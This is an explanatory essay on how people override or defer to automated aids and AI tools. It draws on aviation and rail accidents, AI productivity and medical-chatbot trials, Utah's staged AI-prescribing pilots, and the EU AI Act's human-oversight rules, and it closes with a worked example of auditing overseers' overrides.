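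Pilots often fail to follow collision-avoidance instructions properly. *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (2007), by Kuchar and Drumm of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, describes radar recordings of aircraft near Boston. In 13% of cases, pilots responded as quickly and strongly as TCAS assumes. In 63% they moved in the right direction but too slowly or too gently, and in 24% they moved in the opposite direction. Some of the pilots who moved in the opposite direction had probably seen the other aircraft and decided there was no danger.

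They may well have been right, but overriding TCAS is riskier than overriding an alert in a hospital. A radiologist who wrongly rejects an alert leaves one patient as badly off as without it. A pilot who descends despite a TCAS instruction to climb may hit the other aircraft, because its crew is following a TCAS instruction to descend.

### The collision over Überlingen

That happened on the night of 1 July 2002. A Russian Tupolev airliner, with many schoolchildren on board, and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were flying at the same altitude over southern Germany. A single controller in Zurich was handling two workstations while a colleague rested, and maintenance work had put part of the collision-warning equipment and the main telephone lines out of use. The German accident investigators reconstructed the last minute:

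1. The controller noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend, 43 seconds before the collision.
2. Seven seconds later, TCAS told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew obeyed.
3. The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out that TCAS was telling them to climb. The captain replied that the controller was guiding them down.
4. The controller, who didn't know about the TCAS instructions, told the Tupolev again to descend quickly, and its crew continued down.
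5. The aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board.

The Tupolev's crew overrode a correct TCAS instruction to follow the opposite instruction from a controller, whom they had been trained to obey throughout their careers. The investigators found that the international rules and the TCAS manuals were incomplete and partly contradictory. Professional duty didn't protect this crew, because it led them to obey the controller. Regulators later made it explicit that pilots must follow TCAS even against a controller's instruction.

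The investigators blamed the controller's late instruction as well as the override, and also the managers who had tolerated leaving one person in charge at night. If the controller had said nothing in the last minute, the Tupolev's crew would probably have climbed.

### Protection that was switched off at Southall

On 19 September 1997, a high-speed train from Swansea to London passed a red signal at Southall and hit a freight train crossing its path. Seven people died. The driver had passed two caution signals without slowing down.

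The train had two systems that might have prevented this. The Automatic Warning System sounds a horn at a caution or stop signal and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't respond. Staff had isolated it because of a fault, and the rules allowed the train to stay in service without it. The newer Automatic Train Protection could have stopped the train by itself, but it was switched off because the driver wasn't qualified to use it.

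The driver therefore didn't override or ignore an aid on that journey. The decisions that mattered were made earlier by the people who maintained the train, trained the drivers and wrote the rules. The public inquiry blamed the driver for missing the signals but also criticised the train company's maintenance and the rules that let the train run. A survey of drivers' trust in the two systems would not have revealed any of these earlier decisions.

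### When the automation was wrong

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX show what can happen when a crew needs to override an aid and can't. The aircraft's MCAS software adjusted the tail to push the nose down if a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and it could act again a few seconds after the pilots had corrected it. Boeing hadn't described it in the pilots' manuals.

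On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS soon after Lion Air Flight 610 left Jakarta. The captain countered it more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, who countered it less strongly. The aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, a faulty sensor also triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. By then Boeing had told airlines what to do, and the crew cut the power to the motor that MCAS used. But the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't turn the tail back with the hand wheel. They restored the power, MCAS acted again, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

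Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem within seconds and respond correctly. American accident investigators found that Boeing's tests hadn't included the other alarms that a faulty sensor also sets off. The crews had to work out which of several warnings mattered while the aircraft repeatedly pushed its nose down.

A rule that pilots should always defer to automation would have saved the Tupolev, but it would not have helped these two crews. TCAS is also much easier to override than MCAS was. TCAS only gives an instruction, so pilots can refuse it by flying differently. MCAS moved the tail itself, so pilots had to identify the cause, find the right switches and have enough strength to turn a wheel.

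### What accident reports can't count

Investigators can often use flight recorders, radar tracks, maintenance logs and witnesses to establish a sequence of causes second by second. They can show that an override contributed to a crash and that a different decision at a certain moment would probably have prevented it. One well-documented case can also prove that a failure is possible, as Flight 302 did for the hand wheel.

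Accident investigations can't show how often overrides save lives, because a successful override usually leaves no accident to investigate. On the evening before the Lion Air crash, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault, and an off-duty pilot was in the cockpit with them. They cut the power to the tail motor and landed safely in Jakarta. Their flight became widely known only because the aircraft crashed on its next flight.

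Suppose that pilots override 1,000 collision warnings. In 990 cases, the aircraft would have missed each other anyway. In nine cases, the warning was wrong and the override prevented a collision. In the last case, the warning was right and the override caused a collision that killed many people. The accident files would contain only that last override, and a reader would conclude that pilots should never override a warning, even though overrides prevented nine collisions and caused one. If overrides had instead caused nine collisions and prevented one, the files would contain the nine fatal overrides and omit the one that prevented a collision.

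Accident reports also give no rate, because they don't include the crews who met the same situation and survived. Radar recordings such as those from Boston do provide a rate, since they include encounters that ended safely. To learn which overrides helped, analysts would have to simulate each encounter twice, once with what the pilot did and once with what TCAS advised.

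## Can proper use be predicted before a tool is introduced?

Radar recordings and override logs exist only once people are using an aid. Before then, an employer can ask future users how well they expect to do with it, or rely on a tester. But users have rarely seen how they would do on the same task with and without the aid, and testers often test something other than the job people will do.

### Developers who thought AI made them faster

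*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest check on users' own forecasts. It reports a randomised trial run for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks from software projects they had worked on for five years on average. They predicted how long each task would take with and without AI tools, and a simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for it.

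| Who judged, and when | Effect of AI on completion time |
|---|---|
| Machine-learning experts, in advance | 38% shorter |
| Economists, in advance | 39% shorter |
| The developers, in advance | 24% shorter |
| The developers, afterwards | 20% shorter |
| Measured | 19% longer |

For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the developers expected to need 76 minutes with it, needed 119, and afterwards believed they had needed 80.

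Their predicted times correlated with the real ones at about 0.6, both with AI and without it, so they had a fair idea of which tasks would take long. But they were wrong about how the tool affected them.

Developers could choose not to use the AI on tasks where the trial allowed it, so someone who could tell when it would help should have lost almost no time by having the option. Becker and colleagues list over-optimism about AI as one of five likely causes of the slowdown. Another is the AI's unreliability, since developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions.

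The result is now old, and METR had trouble updating it. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers. For the ten who had also taken part in the first trial, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a plausible range of 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 newcomers, the estimate was 4% less. METR believes the true gain is probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks in case they were randomly assigned to do them without AI.

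The same kind of forecast that was badly wrong in early 2025 may have been roughly right a year later. Optimistic forecasts became more accurate because the tools had improved, not necessarily because developers had become better at judging themselves.

The developers weren't doing safety tasks, and neither the size nor the direction of their error carries over to a lane-keeping aid. They overrated their tool and used it too much, while a driver who switches an aid off may be underrating it. But experience didn't correct the developers because they never did the same task both with and without AI, and the same reason applies to drivers, who never make the same trip twice. The developers could at least time their work, while a driver who has never had an emergency with the aid has nothing comparable to judge it by.

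### Judging one's own results

People also misjudge how well they have done with AI when the task has a score. In *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2026) gave 246 people 20 logic problems from an American law school admission test and let them use ChatGPT. They scored about three points higher than people who had taken the test earlier without AI, but overestimated their own scores by about four points. Those who knew more about AI judged their scores less accurately.

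People often overrate themselves even without AI, so the tool can't account for all of the four points. Still, the result is awkward for employers who plan to ask their most technically knowledgeable staff how well they would work with a new system.

Knowing about the problem may make people more cautious. METR (2026) surveyed people about how AI had changed their work. The median answer was that it made them three times as fast, with a smaller increase in the value of what they produced. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR suspects that its staff had the earlier findings in mind, and gives this as one reason to doubt that everyone else's gains were as large as reported. But lower answers aren't necessarily more accurate, and nobody measured the respondents' work.

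### What a name does to expectations

A driver who is about to use an aid for the first time has even less to go on, and may rely on what the maker calls it. Singer and Jenness (2020), in *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, tested this for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research charity. Ninety drivers learned about the same partially automated driving system, GM's Super Cruise, in a car with its badges covered. Half were told it was called "AutonoDrive" and given material that stressed what it could do, while the other half were told it was called "DriveAssist" and given material that stressed its limits and the driver's responsibility. Both versions contained the same basic safety information.

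The AutonoDrive group expected the car to do more in all eight collision scenarios, including one with a deer walking towards the lane. They were more willing to eat or hold a phone while using the system, and more likely to believe, wrongly, that it responded to vehicles beside and behind the car. Yet 88 of the 90 drivers correctly said that they had to watch the road and be ready to take over at all times. Nearly everyone would have passed a quiz on the driver's duties, so the results would not have shown the difference between the groups.

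The participants then drove with the system for about 35 minutes. Many of the differences remained afterwards, and some grew (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2020). An uneventful drive on a quiet motorway gives no one a reason to doubt that the car would brake for a deer. This may also help explain why so many owners in the American survey misunderstood steering systems that they used regularly.

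The experiment changed the name and the description together, so it can't show how much of the effect came from the name alone. Either way, drivers' predictions of how they would use the system would partly have reflected the brochure.

### A medical chatbot alone and with patients

Unlike users, testers can watch many people and compare them with a group that doesn't have the tool. But they often test only the tool, because that is quicker and cheaper.

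Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured how much this can mislead. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as one about a student with a sudden, severe headache. The researchers asked 1,298 people in Britain what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some had help from one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, often an internet search.

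| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone, given the whole scenario | 95% | 56% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and the control group had 76% higher odds of naming a relevant condition.

The researchers could trace where the models' knowledge failed to reach people's answers. In conversation with real people, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 69% of cases. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out necessary information. The share fell to under 34.5% in people's final answers, because people often left out conditions that the models had mentioned.

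Much of that second loss may not have been disuse, though it looks like it, because people had no good way to tell the chatbot's good suggestions from its bad ones. The models suggested about two conditions per conversation, and only 34% of the suggestions were right. Of the conditions that people listed in the end, 39% were right, which is hardly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

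The models' scores on exam questions did not predict how well people would do when using them. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 medical licensing questions from a standard set, matched to the conditions in the scenarios. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions while people using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario. An exam question supplies all the relevant facts and a list of possible answers, so the model doesn't have to find out what the patient has forgotten to say.

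The researchers also tried replacing the people with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people did. Their choices of action also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or none did. Their results also poorly predicted which scenarios people would find hard. When simulated patients did ten percentage points better at choosing an action, real people did only two or three points better, and for naming conditions there was no relationship.

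Bean and colleagues collected their data in autumn 2024. Today's models are much stronger and may be better at asking patients for missing details, so the figures shouldn't be applied to them. But a developer can't tell from a higher exam score whether a new model does better with patients, because exam scores and participants' results were largely unrelated in this experiment. The participants also weren't ill. Someone with a real headache knows more about it than a volunteer reading a scenario, but may also be frightened or in pain.

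### Tools that change the job

David Woods and Sidney Dekker, researchers in human factors (the study of how people work with technology), described a more general version of this difficulty in *Anticipating the effects of technological change* (2000), which they call the envisioned world problem. A tester wants to know how people will work with a new tool, but can only study how they work now. Once the tool arrives, the work changes, and what the tester learned may no longer apply. Woods and Dekker warn that designers' pictures of the future tend to be vague and poorly supported by evidence, and that different people on a project picture different futures and are all overconfident.

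Both METR trials show the problem. In the first trial, developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing instructions for the AI, waiting for it and checking its output. A developer's speed at writing code is a poor guide to how quickly they can check code written by someone else.

By the second trial, the tools had changed the work so much that METR's measure no longer suited it. Some developers took on different kinds of tasks because AI was good at them. Others started an AI agent on one task and did something unrelated while it ran, then had trouble saying how long the first task had taken.

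The problem is more serious for some aids than for others. A blind-spot lamp barely changes the driver's job, so a tester who knows how people check their mirrors can make a reasonable guess about how they will use it. Partial automation replaces steering with monitoring, and skill at one does not guarantee skill at the other.

### The first day and the sixth month

Even a test with real people doing the real job usually lasts only an hour or two. Singer and Jenness describe two earlier studies of adaptive cruise control that followed drivers for longer.

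In the first, from 2013, Beggiato and Krems gave each of 51 people one of three descriptions of the system. One was accurate, one left out the system's problems, and one added problems it didn't have. The participants then drove with the system in a simulator three times over six weeks, and their beliefs about it gradually became accurate. But those who hadn't been told about the problems lost trust with each drive and ended up trusting the system least, although a test on the first day would have shown that they were keen to use it.

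In the second study, 15 drivers drove the same real route ten times over two months. Their trust and understanding changed most in the early drives and settled after the fifth, or about three and a half hours of driving. They also tended to forget the limitations they had learned about in training unless they had encountered them while driving.

Testers may get a stable picture of drivers' beliefs about cruise control after a few hours. Learning to use a tool well may take much longer. Becker and colleagues saw no clear improvement during developers' first 30 to 50 hours with their main AI tool. The American radiologists who used a blood-clot detector didn't reject its findings at a steady rate until their second year with it.

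The kind of mistake users make can also change over time. Suppose new users resist 30% of an aid's correct interventions, and 2% of these users have stopped watching the road. Six months later, they resist 5%, and 20% of them have stopped watching. Testers who visit on the first day will recommend building trust, while testers who visit later will recommend reducing it. Asking users how much they trust the aid may not reveal the change, because stated trust and behaviour don't always move together. *Dissociation of subjective and objective measures of trust in vehicle automation* (Petkac, Sato and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two diverged in a driving simulator.

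### Average users

A tester usually forecasts a tool's average effect, but most users will see a larger or smaller one. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) reanalysed the data from METR's second trial. AI made developers about 6% faster across the whole sample. The speedup was 12% on tasks where they had predicted a large saving, and 25% for the developer who seemed to benefit most. The 25% is the highest of 57 estimates, so it is probably due partly to luck. The 12% suggests that developers had some idea of where AI would help, even if they were poor judges of how much.

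To predict how well each person will use a safety aid, instead of relying on averages, an employer would have to test them in more emergencies than anyone is likely to arrange. If a driver handles four out of five simulated emergencies well, their long-run success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to over 99%. That range includes both thresholds for accepting an aid in the earlier example, one in three and five in six, so the test wouldn't show whether this driver should use it.

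### Usability tests before a device goes on sale

Makers of medical devices already have to test them with people. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how in its 2016 guidance, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices*. The maker first identifies the critical tasks, those where a mistake could seriously harm someone. It then recruits people like the eventual users, gives them the training real users will get, and watches them use the finished device without help in realistic conditions. The testers record every error and near miss, then ask the participants what went wrong. The FDA recommends at least 15 people from each distinct group of users, such as nurses and patients.

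Fifteen people are enough to find common mistakes:

| Share of users who would make the mistake | Chance that at least one of 15 does |
|---|---|
| 30% | 99.5% |
| 10% | 79% |
| 5% | 54% |
| 1% | 14% |

A test with 15 users would have exposed the problem with the medical chatbots. About two-thirds of users failed to name a relevant condition, so around ten of the 15 would have failed. Bean and colleagues recommend this kind of testing before anyone offers a chatbot to patients, and it costs too little for expense to be a good reason to skip it.

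Usability testing is much worse at predicting disuse. Participants know that someone is watching and that the device is being tested, so they have good reason to respond to its alarms. A nurse who answers all ten alarms in an afternoon's test may ignore most alarms after a month of hearing 200 a day. The FDA recommends a gap between training and testing so that people have time to forget some of what they learned, but a gap of an hour or a few days can't reproduce the effect of a month of false alarms.

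### Practising for emergencies

Simulators let people experience an emergency that they may never meet at work, and airlines rely on them heavily. Practice can change even fast reactions. The drivers who fought an automatic steering manoeuvre on their first drive gripped the wheel less on their second, after the researchers had told them to hold it loosely.

But people can learn an exercise without learning the skill it is meant to teach. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, tested 18 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. When a problem such as a stall came up the way the pilots had practised it, they responded well and in similar ways. When the same problem came as a surprise, their responses were worse and varied widely from pilot to pilot. An airline that judged its pilots by the familiar version would have overestimated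 all of them, and wouldn't have known which ones would respond badly to a surprise.

Practice is therefore more useful if its timing and form are unpredictable. This is easier to arrange for pilots, who regularly return to the simulator, than for drivers, most of whom get no training. Practice doesn't help when the person has too little time to act, as with the drivers who recognised a wrong steering manoeuvre but couldn't stop it before leaving the lane.

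### Teaching what a system can do or where it fails

When people get any instruction, it is usually short, so its content matters. According to Devdiscourse's *AI-powered driving systems may trigger complacency*, a 2026 experiment found that drivers who learned what a partial automation system could do reacted faster in an emergency than drivers in the other groups. Teaching drivers the system's limits had little effect.

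In their own experiment, the researchers gave 55 drivers who had never used such a system one of three introductions: minimal instructions, an explanation centred on the system's capabilities, or one centred on its limitations. The drivers then had to take over during a 15-minute automated drive. The capability group reacted faster than the limitation group, but not significantly faster than the group with minimal instructions. The experiment therefore doesn't show that teaching capabilities speeds up reactions more than minimal instructions do, though with only 15 people in the capability group, it could have missed a real benefit.

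The capability group paid more attention to the car's display, but trust rose by about the same amount in all three groups during the session, whatever the drivers had learned beforehand. Drivers whose trust rose most also reported more mind-wandering.

This seems to clash with the AutonoDrive experiment, in which stressing capabilities gave drivers false beliefs, because "capabilities" meant different things in the two studies. The AutonoDrive material promoted the system, while the 2026 lesson explained how it senses the road and controls the car. A driver who knows that the car finds its lane by detecting painted lines, and not just that it "steers itself", can work out without being told that worn paint will be a problem.

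Promoting a tool can be dangerous. Singer and Jenness describe a German simulator study in which some drivers read an introduction designed to raise their trust in a Level 3 system and others read one designed to lower it. The first group looked away from the road for longer, took over more slowly in a critical situation and were more likely to crash.

People seem to forget a list of limitations, however. The cruise control drivers forgot the limitations they hadn't experienced, and on the Swedish test track 28% of drivers hit an obstacle that the researchers had told them the car might not avoid. The evidence suggests explaining how the system works and then letting people experience some of its failures safely. No study here has compared that combination with either part alone.

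Even a demonstration can backfire, and trainees' ratings may not show it. Some of Singer and Jenness's participants learned about the system from a researcher's on-road demonstration, while others read a guide or watched a video. Those who had the demonstration found their training the most useful, but they also kept their hands off the wheel the most and were the least likely to respond promptly when the system unexpectedly handed back control.

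### Utah's staged release

If tests before launch can't settle how people will use a tool, a regulator can release it gradually and watch what happens. Utah is doing this with an AI system from the company Nolla Health that prescribes acne creams and gels to adults without a doctor's visit. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages:

1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient gets it.
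2. For the next 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions on its own, and a physician reviews them afterwards each day.
3. From then on, a physician reviews a sample every week.

The pilot ends on 5 October 2027. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* give stricter rules for the first stage, with two physicians approving each prescription, but less frequent checks later. These are weekly in the second stage and monthly in the third, and cover at least 10% of prescriptions. To leave the first stage, the system must agree with the physicians at least 95% of the time and must never have missed a "hard stop", such as the rule against treating pregnant patients. A severe adverse event at any stage puts every prescription back under human review.

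The scheme mainly measures how often physicians agree with the AI they are checking. Nolla says clinicians have already agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations. Interpreting that figure requires knowing how often physicians agree with each other. Suppose two physicians working separately would agree on 90% of acne cases, and the AI is about as good as a colleague. Physicians who couldn't see the AI's answer would then disagree with it in about 10% of cases. If physicians who can see the answer disagree in only 4%, they are going along with the AI in six of every ten cases where they would otherwise have chosen differently.

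Utah's officials know about this problem. In its *Regulatory Relief Process*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy asks companies to publish how often reviewers disagree with the AI and how often they disagree with each other. In an earlier pilot, an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, and the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* reports that clinicians agreed with it as often as with one another. In a third pilot, an AI from Legion Health renews psychiatric medication under a stricter standard. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* says that agreement must exceed 98% in the first 250 cases and reach 99% in the next 1,000. If psychiatrists agree with each other less often than that, the AI can pass only when the cases are easy or the reviewers defer to it.

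Agreement between the AI and the physician also can't reveal a mistake they share, since both depend on the photographs and answers that the patient sends in. Many people in the chatbot experiment left out something important, and if an acne patient does the same, the physician may unknowingly approve the wrong cream. Only a later check on the patient would reveal the mistake.

The samples are large enough to catch common problems but not rare ones. If one patient in 1,000 suffers a serious reaction, there is a 39% chance of seeing at least one case among the 500 patients in the second stage. If the system later issues five unsafe prescriptions in a month, a 10% sample has a 59% chance of missing all five. That risk may be acceptable for acne creams, but the same schedule would be much harder to defend for a drug that can kill. Utah doesn't allow the system to handle oral drugs or severe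 acne.

Averages can hide problems here too. Doctronic's system could originally move to the second stage after 250 prescriptions of any kind, so a good record on common drugs could have qualified rarely prescribed ones as well. Utah now requires 250 prescriptions for each group of medicines.

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board called on the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. Officials refused in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That is a good reason for patients in the first stage, but it offers little reassurance about later ones, because the physician's job changes at each stage, from approving prescriptions to auditing them. A clean record in the first stage reflects the work of both the AI and the physician,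 and only the log of their disagreements shows what the AI would have done alone.

None of the stages includes a comparison group, so Utah will struggle to tell whether patients did better than they would have without the app. After about three months of the Doctronic pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents but also no robust evidence of benefits, which the state plans to measure in later phases. Agreement rates also leave out the patients who disuse the tool, either by giving up on the app halfway through or by getting a prescription and never using it.

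The other gap is in measuring how well the physicians review prescriptions. A physician who approves 96 out of 100 may be checking each one carefully or hardly looking. Utah has independent auditors who stress-test the software's safeguards, but its published stages include no similar test of the physicians, such as slipping in a few prescriptions known to be wrong and counting how many they catch.

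## What organisations can ask of human oversight

Utah's staged release of prescribing AI depends on physicians noticing when the system is wrong. Many organisations similarly adopt a system that sometimes makes mistakes and appoint someone who can correct or stop it, an arrangement called human oversight. They assume that this person will step in when the system is wrong and hold back when it is right.

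Leaving correct decisions alone matters as much as reversing mistakes. If a system is right in 95 of 100 cases, an overseer who reverses all five mistakes but also six correct decisions leaves the organisation with six errors instead of five.

### Green's argument

Green (2021), a public policy scholar at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Some policies forbid decisions that an algorithm makes alone. Others say that staff must be free to overrule the algorithm, or that human involvement must be "meaningful". Green's argument against relying on such policies has six steps:

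1. Oversight protects the public only if overseers can tell when the algorithm is wrong.
2. People are bad at this. They accept wrong advice and override right advice.
3. Training overseers, or explaining the algorithm's output to them, hasn't reliably solved the problem.
4. Oversight policies therefore don't prevent the harm that faulty algorithms cause.
5. They do make agencies feel safe in adopting such algorithms, and they let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the results.
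6. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency should therefore have to justify using it and give evidence that the planned oversight works. The public should then be able to review and approve or reject the plan.

One reply to the first step is that oversight has purposes besides catching mistakes. If an agency cuts someone's benefits, they may want a person to listen to them and answer for the decision, even if that person is no more accurate than the algorithm. That is a good reason to involve a human, but it doesn't entitle the agency to promise that the human will catch the algorithm's mistakes.

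Defenders of oversight mostly dispute the second step. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that child-welfare staff often resisted faulty risk scores. It also points out that people may behave differently in an experiment than when facing a real allegation of child abuse. But evidence from real professional work also supports Green, since many doctors ignored useful alerts and many pilots responded badly to collision warnings.

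The third step is an empirical claim that new methods could overturn. In Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments, explanations that adapted to the user's trust improved decisions, though only in a laboratory.

The earlier steps don't fully support the fourth. An overseer who catches a third of a system's mistakes and rarely overturns a correct decision still reduces harm. Green's evidence shows that agencies can't assume oversight will work, but it doesn't show that oversight never works.

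Defenders could accept the sixth step without giving up their case. De-Arteaga and colleagues could test the child-welfare staff only because a technical fault had corrupted some of the scores. Under Green's proposal, the agency would have needed that kind of evidence before using the tool.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Providers, who develop the systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* lists what a system must enable its overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

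- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it in a particular case, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months.

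None of these duties applies yet. Most were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amendment that came into force six days earlier. According to Holistic AI's *Article 113*, which reproduces the amended timetable, Articles 14 and 26 will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in listed fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay.

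The amendment also weakened a general duty on training. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, and now they have to take measures to support that knowledge. They must still choose competent, trained overseers for high-risk systems.

Article 14 addresses the risk of relying on a system too much but doesn't mention relying on it too little. An overseer who reverses half of the system's correct outputs is using a power that the article requires overseers to have. Neither article explicitly requires deployers to measure how many of the system's mistakes their overseers catch, although a regulator might read such a duty into the word "effectively".

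IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that some teams asked to document their human oversight point to an organisational chart and assume that it is enough. A chart shows who has the authority to override the system, but not whether they know when to do so.

The six-month minimum for keeping logs can also be too short for judging overrides. The London mammography study needed 39 months of medical records to find out which overrides had been mistakes.

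### Judges who override risk scores

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) measured the results when bail judges in a large American city overrode an algorithm's recommendations. The judges decide whether defendants wait for trial at home or in jail. By law, they should release most defendants while keeping misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests) low. The algorithm scores each defendant's risk and recommends release or detention. The study covered 37,855 cases and 62 judges.

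Judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain. These figures don't show whether the judges were wrong, because a judge may be more lenient than the algorithm's designers. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For example, if a judge releases 800 of 1,000 defendants, the researchers compare those 800 with the 800 the algorithm scores as lowest risk. If 140 of the judge's group would commit misconduct but only 120 of the algorithm's would, the judge is worse than the algorithm at choosing whom to release.

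By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, their overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nearly 70% of judges would have done better by choosing at random which recommendations to override. But the remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm.

The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They also had similar experience, although the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The better judges seem to have done better because of how they used information that the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, they gave more importance to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the worse judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges were also much more likely to detain low-risk defendants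 after hearing a case in which someone else on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent offence.

A judge with goals other than preventing misconduct would look less skilled than they are. However, the law doesn't allow such goals at this stage, and the researchers got similar results with several definitions of misconduct and for different groups of defendants. A more important limit is that the judges usually decided from a written report before a hearing of less than five minutes, so the result may not apply to overseers who can investigate a case.

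### Screeners who resisted faulty scores

De-Arteaga and colleagues studied staff who had much more information. These staff answer a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, and decide which reports of abuse or neglect the county should investigate. Since August 2016, a tool has given most reports a risk score from 1 to 20. It also flags the most serious cases for investigation, and staff need a supervisor's approval to reject a flagged case.

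For some time, a fault caused the tool to read certain records as zero, so some families got the wrong score. The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared them with what the screeners had seen and done in 11,802 reports.

Screeners sent 66% of flagged cases for investigation, but only 57% of those flagged by mistake. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. When the score shown was between 11 and 15, they chose to investigate almost 60% of cases whose true score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. Their choices seem to have been good, since social workers who visited the families offered services in more than half of the underestimated cases and in 15% of the others.

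The screeners may not have realised that the scores were faulty. They had heard the call and could look up the family's records in a separate system that the fault didn't affect. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these conditions probably helped, and ask whether staff who start after a tool arrives would do as well.

The screeners still sent most of the wrongly flagged cases for investigation. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), a later and more rigorous analysis, found a slight automation bias in cases where screeners needed a supervisor's approval to reject the tool's advice. It also found that racial and socioeconomic disparities were substantially smaller with the screeners involved than they would have been with the algorithm alone.

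The two studies tested different abilities. The judges had to improve on an algorithm that was working normally, and most made its results worse. The screeners had to avoid being misled by a partly broken one, and they often did. An overseer might be good at one and bad at the other, so evidence that people can catch a malfunction doesn't justify letting them adjust every ordinary decision.

Override rates would have misled a manager in both places. The screeners were responding to real information when they rejected about a third of the flags, though a manager might have seen this as stubbornness. Among the judges, a similar override rate could mean that a judge was either improving on the algorithm or doing worse than chance.

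### Sorting decisions into four cells

To judge its overseers, an organisation needs to know when the system was right. Suppose a bus company uses an AI system to check brake sensors each morning and recommend whether to send each bus out or hold it for repair. An inspector sees the recommendation and makes the final decision. For each bus, the company logs the recommendation, the inspector's decision, the reason for any override and, where it can find out, whether the brakes were faulty.

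In this invented example, the records for 1,000 buses look like this:

| | System was right | System was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector followed it | 860 | 40 |
| Inspector overrode it | 40 | 60 |

The system alone would have made 100 errors. The inspectors corrected 60 of these but added 40 of their own, leaving 80. Oversight therefore reduced errors by 20, less than the 60 corrections might suggest.

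At a second depot, inspectors also override 100 recommendations in 1,000, but only ten of those recommendations are wrong. The inspectors leave 90 of the system's errors in place and add 90 new ones, for a total of 180. The company should expect the same result if inspectors chose 100 recommendations to override at random. Both depots have an override rate of 10%, so the company needs the four cells to see that the second depot would do better without the override.

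A company can use the reasons in the log to find out which kinds of override are worth keeping. Suppose that in 50 of the first depot's 100 overrides, the inspector cited something the system couldn't detect, such as a driver's report of a grinding noise, and that 40 of those were correct. In the other 50, the inspector only disagreed with the system's reading of the sensors, and 20 were correct. If the company allowed only the first kind, the final number of errors would fall from 80 to 70. This works only if inspectors give their real reasons, which they may stop doing once they know which ones the company accepts.

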